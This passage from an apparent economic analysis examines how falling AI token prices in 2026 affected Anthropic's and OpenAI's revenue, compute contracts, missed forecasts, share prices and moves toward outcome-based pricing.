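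Those customers are free to leave, as Kahn emphasised. Anthropic's $13.8 billion of contracted revenue covers about a fifth of the payments due in the next year.

Some of the commitments are less binding than others. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts in the October prospectus and found that about 70%, or $441 billion, could not be cancelled. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕倩, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that about $213.8 billion of the updated total comes with termination rights or with conditions that must be met before the arrangements take effect. The conditions include the partner raising the money, finishing the building and getting permits.

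Anthropic can easily afford the first year of payments. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes by September 2027. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised, and expects it to need even more computing than it has ordered. The greater danger is in 2028 to 2030, when the payments are much larger and nobody knows what a token will sell for.

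The contracts are also how Anthropic plans to fix its third-quarter problem. Long-term capacity costs less than short-term capacity, and Anthropic expects to switch to it as new data centers open. It will buy the chips itself in some of those data centers, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. Contracts at today's prices will prove cheap if rents keep rising, but if demand disappoints and rents fall, Anthropic will pay more for its chips than rivals who waited.

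OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so investors don't have a similar schedule of its payments. Its 2025 accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors treats as reported rather than filed, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for each dollar of revenue. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore entered the 2026 price war with much less room to cut prices than Anthropic, though its revenue has grown a lot since then.

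OpenAI also depends more on new money from investors. Yicai reported in November that the company had lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, which is slightly less than its operating loss in 2025.

### Cloud backlogs and borrowed money

Cloud companies count AI companies' compute commitments in their backlog, the total value of customer orders, which investors treat as a forecast of revenue. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, for example, was about $121.3 billion in the amended prospectus, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier. But even a non-cancellable contract is worth only what the customer can pay. If falling token prices left Anthropic or OpenAI short of cash, the cloud companies would have to renegotiate or find other customers for the same chips.

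Google and Microsoft could absorb such a loss more easily than the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, sometimes called neoclouds. Many of these, including CoreWeave, borrow to build data centers before they have signed tenants. Roytburg reported that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of the bonds financing this construction vulnerable if token prices don't hold up. Losses on those bonds would be smaller than $300 billion unless the buildings and chips turned out to be worthless.

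Falling token prices affect these borrowers only through chip rents, which have been rising. In an invented example, a builder borrows $800 million for five years at 10% interest, so it owes about $211 million a year. Its data center earns $350 million a year in rent and costs $70 million to run, which leaves $280 million for debt payments. Rents could fall by about 20% before the builder missed a payment. A builder that still had no tenants would miss its first payment.

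AI companies also depend on their partners' lenders. Anthropic warned that some of its partners rely on outside financing, and that if lenders pull back, new capacity could arrive late, be smaller than planned or cost more. Anthropic might then have to rent more chips at short notice, as it did in the third quarter. Weak token prices could therefore raise an AI company's costs while reducing its revenue, by making lenders less willing to finance new capacity.

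### How quickly a model must earn back its training cost

The chip contracts run for up to two decades, but a model earns most of its money within months. Top models on OpenRouter lose nearly all of their revenue share in the first year. In the December 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues use this decline to calculate a typical top model's lifetime revenue. They express it as a multiple of the model's annualised revenue four weeks after launch, and discount later revenue at 10% a year.

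| Growth in total market revenue per year | Lifetime revenue, in months of early sales |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 2.7-fold | 6 months |
| 4.5-fold | 8 months |
| 12-fold, as on OpenRouter | 14 months |

In a market that isn't growing, a model that reaches an annual revenue rate of $3 billion in its fourth week will bring in about $1.2 billion.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue has grown about 3-fold and 4.5-fold a year. At those rates and a 60% margin, a model must reach annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within four weeks. If a price war cut the margin to 40%, by the same formula it would need 3.9 to 4.7 times, or about 50% more early revenue, while each token brought in less.

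Price cuts on existing models are a fairly new part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they observed, in data that run to October 2026. Prices for a given level of capability still fell 71% a year, because new models offered more for the money. Companies with older models lost customers but kept their prices. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol six weeks after launch, it earned less per token from a model that was probably about to lose market share anyway.

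The decline also varies with the type of work. A top model's share of programming tokens halves in about nine weeks and its share of role-play tokens in about seven months, but the researchers found no decline in translation. Anthropic depends heavily on programming, so its models probably lose share quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

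Azhar's figure is consistent with Anthropic keeping many of its customers, because they move to its next model. This is how spending by its year-old customers could grow ninefold. Customers on OpenRouter leave for rivals more easily.

A company also doesn't have to earn back all its research spending from a single model. Data, methods and infrastructure carry over to the next one, and the researchers estimate that the resulting lead over rivals shrinks by only 39–50% a year. No AI company discloses how much of its spending goes to a single model and how much to work that carries over. Whatever the split, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had enough revenue left after serving costs in 2025 to cover the estimated loss in value of its models. OpenAI would have had enough if the cost of serving free users were left out. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so much that its 2026 result should be considerably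 better.

### Who gains from lower prices

Much of the profit that AI companies lose goes to their customers. Kharazian told Phillips that businesses can now get a good return from "a fairly cheap model".

Companies that build products on the models gain the most per dollar of sales, because tokens are one of their main costs. Suppose a company sells an AI writing tool for $30 a month and pays $12 for the tokens each subscriber uses. Its gross margin is 60%, and it would rise to 80% if token prices halved. Its competitors get the same saving, though, so part of it will eventually reach subscribers as lower prices or better service.

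These companies can also play suppliers off against one another. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which gives it more control over its costs. Switching takes some effort because a company has to test the new model on its own work. On OpenRouter, customers take five and a half weeks to complete about half of their move to a better or cheaper option.

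Zhang and colleagues also compared what customers gain from a better AI model with what rival AI companies lose. In their market model, rivals lose about three quarters as much as customers gain without paying for it. They conclude that AI companies invest less in better models than would be best for society, because so much of the benefit goes to others. The result relies on a simplified account of how customers choose and assumes that rivals don't change their own investment in response.

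Owners of scarce chips also gained in 2026, because higher rents gave them a larger share of what customers paid for tokens. They will keep that gain only while AI companies need more chips than builders can supply.

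## Which revenue forecasts were missed, and were prices the cause?

OpenAI and Anthropic both fell short of high expectations in late 2026, but falling token prices were probably not the main cause. Lower prices may explain up to a third of OpenAI's shortfall in November and up to two-fifths of Anthropic's in September. Unpopular models, stronger rivals and summer holidays probably account for most of the rest. Revenue far exceeded other forecasts from the past two years, although prices were falling then too.

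| Forecast | Outcome | Likely role of token prices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion by the end of September 2026 (investors and press) | about $50 billion | almost none |
| OpenAI's run rate at about $62 billion by the end of November 2026 (internal) | about $50 billion | up to a third of the gap |
| Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion by the end of 2026 (investors) | $71 billion in September, $81 billion in October | up to two-fifths of the gap in September |
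| Weaker AI demand after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model (share prices, January 2025) | OpenAI's revenue more than tripled that year | usage grew faster than prices fell |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together at $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | usage grew faster than prices fell |
| Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $35–44 billion (Rolfes) | heading for more than $50 billion | usage grew faster than prices fell |

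### OpenAI's stalled autumn

OpenAI first disappointed investors in October, when it told them that its annualised revenue had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than the figure in earlier press reports (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*). AI shares fell on the news, and some chip companies lost several days' gains (吕, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支*).

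Blake attributes the gap to different ways of counting revenue. OpenAI's quarterly results also suggest that a $70 billion run rate in September was never realistic. The company took in $10 billion between July and September, so its monthly sales would have had to roughly double each month to reach that rate. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, gives $70 billion as OpenAI's target for the end of the year, and some people may have mistaken the target for the current figure.

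OpenAI missed its own forecast in November. Its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of the month, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, as reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The forecast must therefore have been about $62 billion, which is also where OpenAI would have been if it had grown steadily by 12% a month from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December.

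Over the summer OpenAI had grown about twice as fast as that. Its revenue was $10 billion for the whole quarter and its run rate was $50 billion at the end, which implies that sales rose about 27% a month if the run rate is based on one month's sales. Growth was slower if OpenAI annualises a week or a day instead, and the company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate. Either way, growth seems to have stopped abruptly.

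The Journal's sources partly blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well it operated a computer. Rivals were also improving. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, was taking market share on OpenRouter, and Amazon released a well-received open model called Ergo at the start of December.

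GPT-6.2 probably arrived too late to explain the whole stall. OpenAI was still adding models to the GPT-6.1 family on 27 October, so GPT-6.2 probably came out later. It was available by 18 November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis included it in a ranking. It was probably on sale for about one of the two months in which revenue stood still, so something else probably held back revenue in October.

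This is an inference, because only the September and November figures are public. Revenue could have risen in October and then dropped after the GPT-6.2 launch, in which case the model would matter more. Flat sales seem more likely, though, since customers who disliked GPT-6.2 could keep using GPT-6.1. A company that releases a disappointing model mostly misses out on the growth a good one would have brought.

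### Could OpenAI's price cuts explain the stall?

The September price cuts seem a more likely cause of October's slow growth in spending on OpenAI's tokens than GPT-6.2. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about half the previous prices on 22 September, and the cheaper-to-run GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Customers therefore did most of their switching to these models in October. Businesses on Ramp spent only 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens that month.

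But OpenAI had also cut some prices by up to 80% at the end of July, and its sales kept growing rapidly for two more months. A price cut evidently doesn't have to stop growth, at least when customers like the models.

The elasticity estimates give a rough upper limit on how much of OpenAI's revenue shortfall falling prices could explain. Suppose its effective price fell 21% in both October and November, or 38% in total. If the market's short-run elasticity is between 0.6 and 1, metered revenue ended up between 0% and 17% lower than at constant prices. If metered sales are about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, the loss is at most 7% of total revenue, or about a third of the 20% shortfall. The share could be higher if prices fell faster in November, as EconoTimes' figures for the wider market suggest.

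Anthropic is a useful comparison because it launched the cheaper Opus 5.5 on the same day as GPT-6 Sol. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic's run rate then rose about 14%, from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from metered sales | about 40% (assumed) | 80% |
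| Fall in the cost of one coding-agent step, 22–29 September | 62% | 39% |
| Revenue lost if all metered work moved to the cheaper model and usage didn't grow | 25% | 31% |
| Run rate afterwards | flat over October and November | up 14% in October |

Anthropic stood to lose at least as much as OpenAI from the September price cuts, yet it grew and OpenAI didn't, most likely because customers preferred Anthropic's new model. Lower prices may still have held back both companies. The comparison also covers only one month, because Anthropic has not published a figure for November.

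OpenAI also chose its own prices. If it set the fourth-quarter forecast after the September launches, the forecast already included the lower prices, and OpenAI overestimated how many extra tokens it would sell. If it set the forecast earlier, it missed partly because it hadn't anticipated the price cuts.

Weak sales can also lead to price cuts. OpenAI's slow start to 2026 came before the price war, and the company later cut prices, reportedly in part to revive growth.

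Part of the stall may also be seasonal. If OpenAI's figure covers the four weeks to 30 November, it includes Thanksgiving and the day after, when many American offices are closed. That leaves 18 working days, one fewer than in the last four weeks of September. Losing one working day would reduce metered revenue by about 5% and total revenue by about 2%.

### How OpenAI and investors responded

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It pointed to its advertising sales and cybersecurity products, and said its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. If business customers accounted for half of the $50 billion at the end of September, their annualized spending rose from $12.5 billion to $25 billion over the summer. That is an impressive rise during a price war, but it happened before the stall, so it doesn't contradict the Journal's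 report.

The stall came while OpenAI was raising money. The company had already lowered its funding target to $20 billion and reduced its asking valuation, and Forlini reports that it was struggling to raise even that amount. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned. A source told Fortune that the company has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. But Blake cites projections that OpenAI will use up about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, so it will probably need much more money from investors before the end of the decade.

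On Friday 4 December, after the Journal's report, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei 2.7%, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), which quotes The Guardian. An analyst quoted in the same article blamed both the news about OpenAI's sales and a Senate hearing the day before, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced hostile questions.

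Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day. If investors had blamed the stall on falling token prices, they would probably have sold Anthropic too, since it depends on metered sales much more than OpenAI does. They seem to have treated the stall as OpenAI's own problem, or expected Anthropic to win the customers OpenAI was losing.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and about 47% between the second and third. Anthropic gave investors its preliminary third-quarter figures at a private meeting on 14 October. That day shares in CoreWeave fell 15%, in its competitor Nebius 10% and in the software and cloud company Oracle 9%, according to 吕. American inflation figures released that day were also higher than expected, and higher interest rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centers, so Anthropic's results were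 probably only part of the reason for the declines.

Investors had expected Anthropic's run rate to pass $100 billion by the end of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The outlet calculated that monthly growth fell from about 33% in the first seven months of the year to between 3.4% and 6.6% in August and September. Blodget (2026) also estimated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic barely grew from July to September. At the new pace, Anthropic would have ended the year at about $89 billion.

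华尔街见闻 attributes the slowdown to falling token prices. It cites a record low in an index of Anthropic's token prices and argues that prices were falling faster than Anthropic could turn extra usage into revenue.

Anthropic's own estimate, that price cuts cost it about $600 million of revenue in the quarter, suggests a smaller effect. How much of the slowdown this explains depends on what Anthropic should have earned:

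| If Anthropic had | Missing revenue | Share explained by price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| grown 144% again | $11.2 billion in the quarter | 5% |
| added as many dollars as in the second quarter | $1.4 billion in the quarter | 42% |
| stayed on a steady path from $65 billion in July to $100 billion in December | $6.2 billion a year by the end of September | 39% |

The first row is a poor standard for comparison, because no company of this size could keep more than doubling its sales every three months. The other two rows are closer to what investors expected, and they suggest that price cuts explain about two-fifths of the shortfall. That share is probably an upper limit, because the $600 million doesn't subtract the extra usage that lower prices brought in. But the figure also leaves out customers who moved to cheaper models, so the real share could be somewhat larger.

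### Model quality and the summer holidays

Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's bad quarter mostly on its models. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra, released in early September, was impressive. Some businesses also worried about how long Anthropic kept the data they sent to Fable, its strongest model. On 1 September Anthropic released an improved version of Fable and new privacy safeguards for business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These changes suggest that Anthropic took the complaints seriously.

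Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and there is some support for this in the number of working days. Anthropic's September run rate was based on 28 days of usage that included Labor Day, leaving 19 working days, compared with 20 in the corresponding periods in July and October.

| | July to September | September to October |
|---|---|---|
| Reported growth in run rate | 4.5% a month | 14% |
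| Growth per working day | 7% a month | 8% |

After this adjustment, growth looks nearly the same before and after the end of September. The adjustment is too strong, because Anthropic has customers outside the United States, some agents run on holidays, and subscriptions don't depend on working days. But even half of it would make the summer slowdown and the October rebound look much smaller.

October is the best test of the argument that lower prices caused the slowdown. 华尔街见闻 expected Anthropic would have to grow 10–13% a month in the fourth quarter to reach $100 billion, and doubted it could with prices at record lows. Anthropic grew 14% in October, the first full month of cheaper Opus prices. It now needs to grow about 11% a month in November and December.

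The rebound may have come from the end of the holidays and from Opus 5.5, which was better as well as cheaper than its predecessor. The lower price may also have won customers from rivals, so the rebound doesn't show that prices have no effect on revenue. One good month doesn't establish a trend, and Anthropic warned investors that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI's revenue also grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, to about three times its level a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Anthropic's 47% growth therefore looks weak mainly in comparison with its own growth in the spring. Anthropic added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, compared with a little over $3 billion for OpenAI.

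### Anthropic's share price

Investors' opinion of Anthropic changed several times within weeks of its listing. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70–78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Strong demand raised the price to $83. Anthropic (2026) reported an offering of 1.127 billion shares, including extra shares for the banks that managed the sale, or about $93.5 billion at that price.

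| Date (2026) | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first close | just over $97 | +17% |
| Week of 24 November, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December | about $120 | +45% |

Anthropic's shares rose on their first day even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they dropped below the offer price. One analyst called this "the real price discovery", while analysts at three other firms stayed positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The shares then rose by nearly 16% on one Monday (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

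The share price rose more than 60% in under two weeks, from its lowest point to 4 December. The outlook for token prices can't have improved that much so quickly, so the share price is a poor guide to whether price cuts are hurting Anthropic. The recovery does show that investors were willing to pay a high price for the company's growth after the slowdown, the operating loss and the September price cuts were public.

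Anthropic has about 13 billion shares, so the offer price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or 13 times its October run rate. At $120 a share it is worth about $1.6 trillion, or 19 times, close to the 20.5 times that private investors paid in May, when revenue was growing much faster. Buyers at $120 are therefore counting on a lot of future growth, which a price war could still prevent.

### The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

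Investors had a similar scare in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at about 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model with far fewer chips than American companies were buying. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips and have to charge much less for their models.

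Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, and for the next year he was right about both usage and revenue. Token spending on Ramp rose sharply, and OpenAI's revenue grew from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025. Nvidia's shares had recovered the loss by June.

One reason is that most customers didn't end up paying R1's low price. DeepSeek lowered the price of one level of quality, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling better models, and many customers spent the money they saved on those.

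The early 2025 episode is weaker evidence about 2026. Most companies spent very little on AI then, so their budgets had plenty of room to grow, but by late 2026 AI had become a large cost for the heaviest users. This time, OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut the prices of their own best-selling models, so customers can save money without switching providers.

### Forecasts that were too low

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July, five months early. AI experts also predicted too little progress, though they did better than the superforecasters, while the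 leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. OpenAI's internal forecast for the fourth quarter was also too optimistic.

Rolfes's June forecast of Anthropic's 2026 revenue was also too low, in a year when prices fell unusually fast. If Anthropic keeps earning at its October run rate through the fourth quarter, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, a fifth above the top of Rolfes's range.

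How well the two companies have done also depends on whose forecast they are compared with. The investor Brad Gerstner argued that they needed a combined run rate of $180–200 billion by the end of 2026 to justify what investors were paying for AI companies, according to 华尔街见闻. Their latest figures, $81 billion for Anthropic in October and $50 billion for OpenAI in November, total $131 billion.

| Combined run rate expected by the end of 2026 | Latest figure compared with it |
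|---|---|
| Superforecasters: $90 billion | 46% higher |
| Gerstner's minimum: $180 billion | 27% lower |
| Gerstner's upper figure: $200 billion | 35% lower |

The comparison is rough because the total mixes Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue, and Anthropic's figure is a month older. The companies will probably still beat the superforecasters' forecast easily, because the superforecasters underestimated how fast token use would grow. But the companies will probably miss Gerstner's minimum, which would require them to add $49 billion by the end of December, nearly as much as OpenAI's run rate. His target assumed that revenue would nearly double in five months during a price war.

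## Can AI companies stop revenue from depending on token prices?

AI companies have so far only partly stopped their revenue from depending on token prices. In 2026 they tried charging more for their best models, charging for finished work, earning more from subscriptions and advertising, and raising prices while metering customers more strictly. Charging for finished work comes closest to earning them a share of the work's value, but they do it mostly in customer service, where competition is already lowering the price.

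### Premium models

Anthropic kept the price of its very best model through the summer price war, while prices below it fell steeply. These are list prices per million output tokens:

| Model line | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable (5, then 5.1) | $50 | $50 | none |
| Anthropic's Opus (5, then 5.5) | $25 | $20 | −20% |
| OpenAI's Sol (GPT-5.6, then GPT-6.1) | $30 | $10 | −67% |
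| OpenAI's Luna (GPT-5.6, then GPT-6) | $6 | $0.50 | −92% |

OpenAI also charged $10 for input and $50 for output when it launched Astra in September. These prices are very profitable if customers pay them. PitchBook estimated in July that a top model costs $6–8 per million output tokens to serve, which leaves a gross margin of about 86% at $50. At an output price of $10, the margin would be about 30%, though GPT-6.1 Sol may well be cheaper to serve than the models PitchBook had in mind.

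The premium is smaller than the gap in list prices. Anthropic cut Fable's cached-input price by 75%, so a typical coding-agent step costs 37% less than it did in July. Few businesses bought Fable 5 at first, although among Ramp's customers, Anthropic earned about twice as much per token from Fable as from its other models. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of tokens but only 23% of spending, so it earned slightly less per token than OpenAI's average despite its high list price, probably because coding agents re-read so much cached text.

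Anthropic seems to have more pricing power than OpenAI. In early September its effective price on Ramp was about 90 cents per million tokens, about 1.9 times OpenAI's 48 cents. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's price had not fallen below about 90 cents since June. Based on the price falls in the same article, it was about 1.5 times OpenAI's at the start of August.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, nonetheless told Roytburg that Anthropic's edge "is wearing down", because OpenAI was winning a growing share of tokens with its lower prices. A company can keep its price up for a while by giving up volume. The October figures are consistent with this. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay Anthropic rose 1.1 points to 44.8%, while OpenAI's stayed at 40.6%, but spending on Anthropic's tokens grew only 0.5%. Kharazian expects more pressure on prices from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose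 share of businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month.

### Why a premium depends on a lead

Customers have good reason to pay more for a reliable model when failures are expensive. PitchBook compared Claude Opus 4.8, which cost 60 cents for one attempt at a typical agent task, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which cost about 13 cents. It assumed that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time:

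cost per finished task = (price per attempt + $17 × failure rate) / success rate

A finished task therefore costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, although Muse Spark's tokens are far cheaper. The formula also gives the most a customer should pay for the 90% model as the cheap one improves:

| Success rate of the cheap model | Cost per finished task with the cheap model | Most the 90% model can charge per attempt |
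|---|---|---|
| 75% | $5.83 | $3.55 |
| 80% | $4.41 | $2.27 |
| 85% | $3.15 | $1.13 |
| 90% | $2.03 | $0.13 |

Opus stops being worth its 60 cents once Muse Spark succeeds 87.6% of the time. Anthropic could therefore lose its premium just because a rival's model improved. The success rates and the $17 are PitchBook's assumptions, so the exact dollar figures matter less than how quickly the values in the last column fall. For work where a failure costs almost nothing, such as a first draft, the cheaper model is better value even if its quality is much lower.

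Leading AI models have not stayed ahead for long. On OpenRouter, a top model typically loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks. Kharazian told Phillips that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move between providers when a new model comes out. Ramp concluded that to sell models like Fable, AI companies would have to improve on Fable and keep competitors from coming close, which looked increasingly out of reach.

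PitchBook argued in July that AI companies were dividing the market into cheap and premium tiers, and that only the cheap tier was in a price war. It said this view would be wrong if OpenAI or Anthropic cut flagship prices by 15% or more before the end of August, and it gave Anthropic a 70% chance of holding its price. Anthropic held its price until September, but OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third on 21 August. By PitchBook's own test, the price war was not limited to the cheap tier.

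A premium supports a valuation based on the value of work only in a limited way. Customers pay for the advantage over the next-best model, however valuable the work is. The company must therefore win back its lead every few months, for years, and the number of buyers may also be small. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, expects the most advanced AI to become concentrated in large companies that can afford it, according to 许, in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*

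### Charging for finished work

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Goldman Sachs conference in September that she would love to "get us away from token-counting", Roytburg reported. Notes on her talk in 北向牧风's *高盛TMT大会实录* describe a path from subscriptions to usage fees to payment for results. Friar also said that OpenAI's models needed 68% fewer output tokens than competitors' for the same result. That efficiency lowers OpenAI's revenue per task when it charges by the token, but OpenAI would keep the saving if it charged for the result.

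OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted in July that companies would shift towards outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor has an interest in this shift because he co-founded Sierra, a customer-service company that already charges this way.

Under outcome-based pricing, customers pay only when the AI delivers a defined result. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at launch. Fin's resolution rate later rose from about 35% to about 65%.

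Suppose a customer sends Fin 10,000 conversations a month. At launch, a cost of $1.21 per resolution works out at about 42 cents per conversation, resolved or not. For simplicity, the table treats all of that cost as tokens:

| | Resolved | Customer pays | Cost to Fin | Left for Fin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3,500 | $3,465 | $4,235 | −$770 |
| Fin resolves 65% | 6,500 | $6,435 | $4,235 | $2,200 |
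| Same, but each conversation takes twice the tokens | 6,500 | $6,435 | $8,470 | −$2,035 |
| Same as the second row, but token prices halve | 6,500 | $6,435 | $2,118 | $4,317 |

The seller bears the risk when a task takes more tokens than expected. In the third row, the customer's bill stays at $6,435 and Fin loses money, whereas a customer who bought the tokens directly would have paid twice as much. The seller also gains when tokens get cheaper, as in the last row. The risk is large, because Gartner predicts that a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, and a company still charging $0.99 would then lose over $2 on each one.

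Intercom's chief executive has said that Fin now has margins typical of software. Rike and Buchanan attribute most of the improvement to the higher resolution rate. In the example, though, the higher rate raises the margin only from −22% to 34%, far below the 80% median they cite for software. If the chief executive is right, cheaper computing must have contributed more than they suggest.

Outcome pricing doesn't protect OpenAI and Anthropic from falling token prices when other companies sell the outcomes. A company like Fin that sells outcomes still buys or produces the tokens, and it keeps every dollar it saves on them, so it has a stronger reason to buy fewer of OpenAI's tokens. Intercom, for example, replaced a GPT model that cost $250,000 a month for summaries with its own version of an open-weight model and saved nearly all of that money.

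In recent months, OpenAI has let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. OpenAI therefore bears the cost of failed attempts. 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026) cites a survey of 8,128 users in which agents completed about three quarters of the work they received. At that rate, OpenAI would have to charge about a third more per completed task than one attempt costs to break even. If customers can choose how to pay, those with the hardest tasks will also tend to choose the contract where failures are free.

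### How far outcome pricing has spread

Several other companies charged for results in 2026:

| Company | Customers pay for | Protection if the AI falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | support tasks completed without human help | no charge |
| Salesforce | in some custom contracts, extra sales or savings | depends on the contract |
| Cognition | coding agents | up to $10 million in credits if the work is worth less than the fee |
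| HubSpot | resolved support conversations | no charge |

Cognition's guarantee covers riskier work than customer service, but it compensates customers with credits for Cognition's own product, which cost the company less than cash refunds would. Amazon is also using business results to sell AI. *Forget tokens* (Knight, 2026) reports that an Amazon cloud executive said at the company's December conference that business leaders care about resolution rates and stock turnover rather than tokens.

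Uptake of outcome pricing is still modest. Rike and Buchanan cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. A Gartner analyst estimated that 13% of service agreements use it. Decagon, which offers customer service contracts priced by conversation or by outcome, says most of its customers prefer to pay per conversation. A fixed fee per conversation is easier to budget for and leaves less room for disputes over whether a problem was resolved. Fin, for example, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer stays silent for 24 hours, but some of those customers may have given up.

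Disputes are harder to settle when the fee depends on revenue. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wants to charge $2 for helping a customer earn $20 or $40 more, 机器之心 reports. If the customer's sales rise 20% after three months with an AI agent, the two sides have to agree on how much of the rise, if any, came from other causes, such as a new product or the season.

### How much of the work's value the seller keeps

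Outcome pricing is the alternative that best fits a valuation based on the value of work, because the seller can compare its fee with the cost of having a person do the same work. So far, the fees are a small part of that cost. Intercom's chief executive put the cost of a human resolution at $26, so Fin earns about 4 cents for each dollar of human work it replaces. The earlier estimate of $240 billion a year for the whole industry assumed 20 cents. At Fin's rate, it falls to about $46 billion, less than OpenAI's current run rate. Customer service probably isn't typical, since it is one of the easier jobs to automate, but it is where outcome pricing has been tested most.

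Competition also lowers prices when companies charge for outcomes. In April, HubSpot moved from charging $1.00 for every conversation to $0.50 for every resolved one. If its agent resolves 65% of conversations, HubSpot's revenue per conversation fell about 67%, from $1.00 to about 33 cents. Any rival with a similar success rate can undercut a price per resolution, just as it can undercut a price per token. Outcome pricing is safest in work where few competitors can match the seller's results, and the seller has to keep that lead.

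### Subscriptions, advertising and security

Subscription fees don't fall when tokens get cheaper, and OpenAI has much more of this income than Anthropic:

| Share of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metered use | 80% | probably less than half |
| Subscriptions | 20% | nearly half from consumers, plus company plans |
| Advertising | none | 2–2.5% |

The advertising share is OpenAI's $1 billion annual advertising rate at the end of August divided by total run rates of $40–50 billion in August and September.

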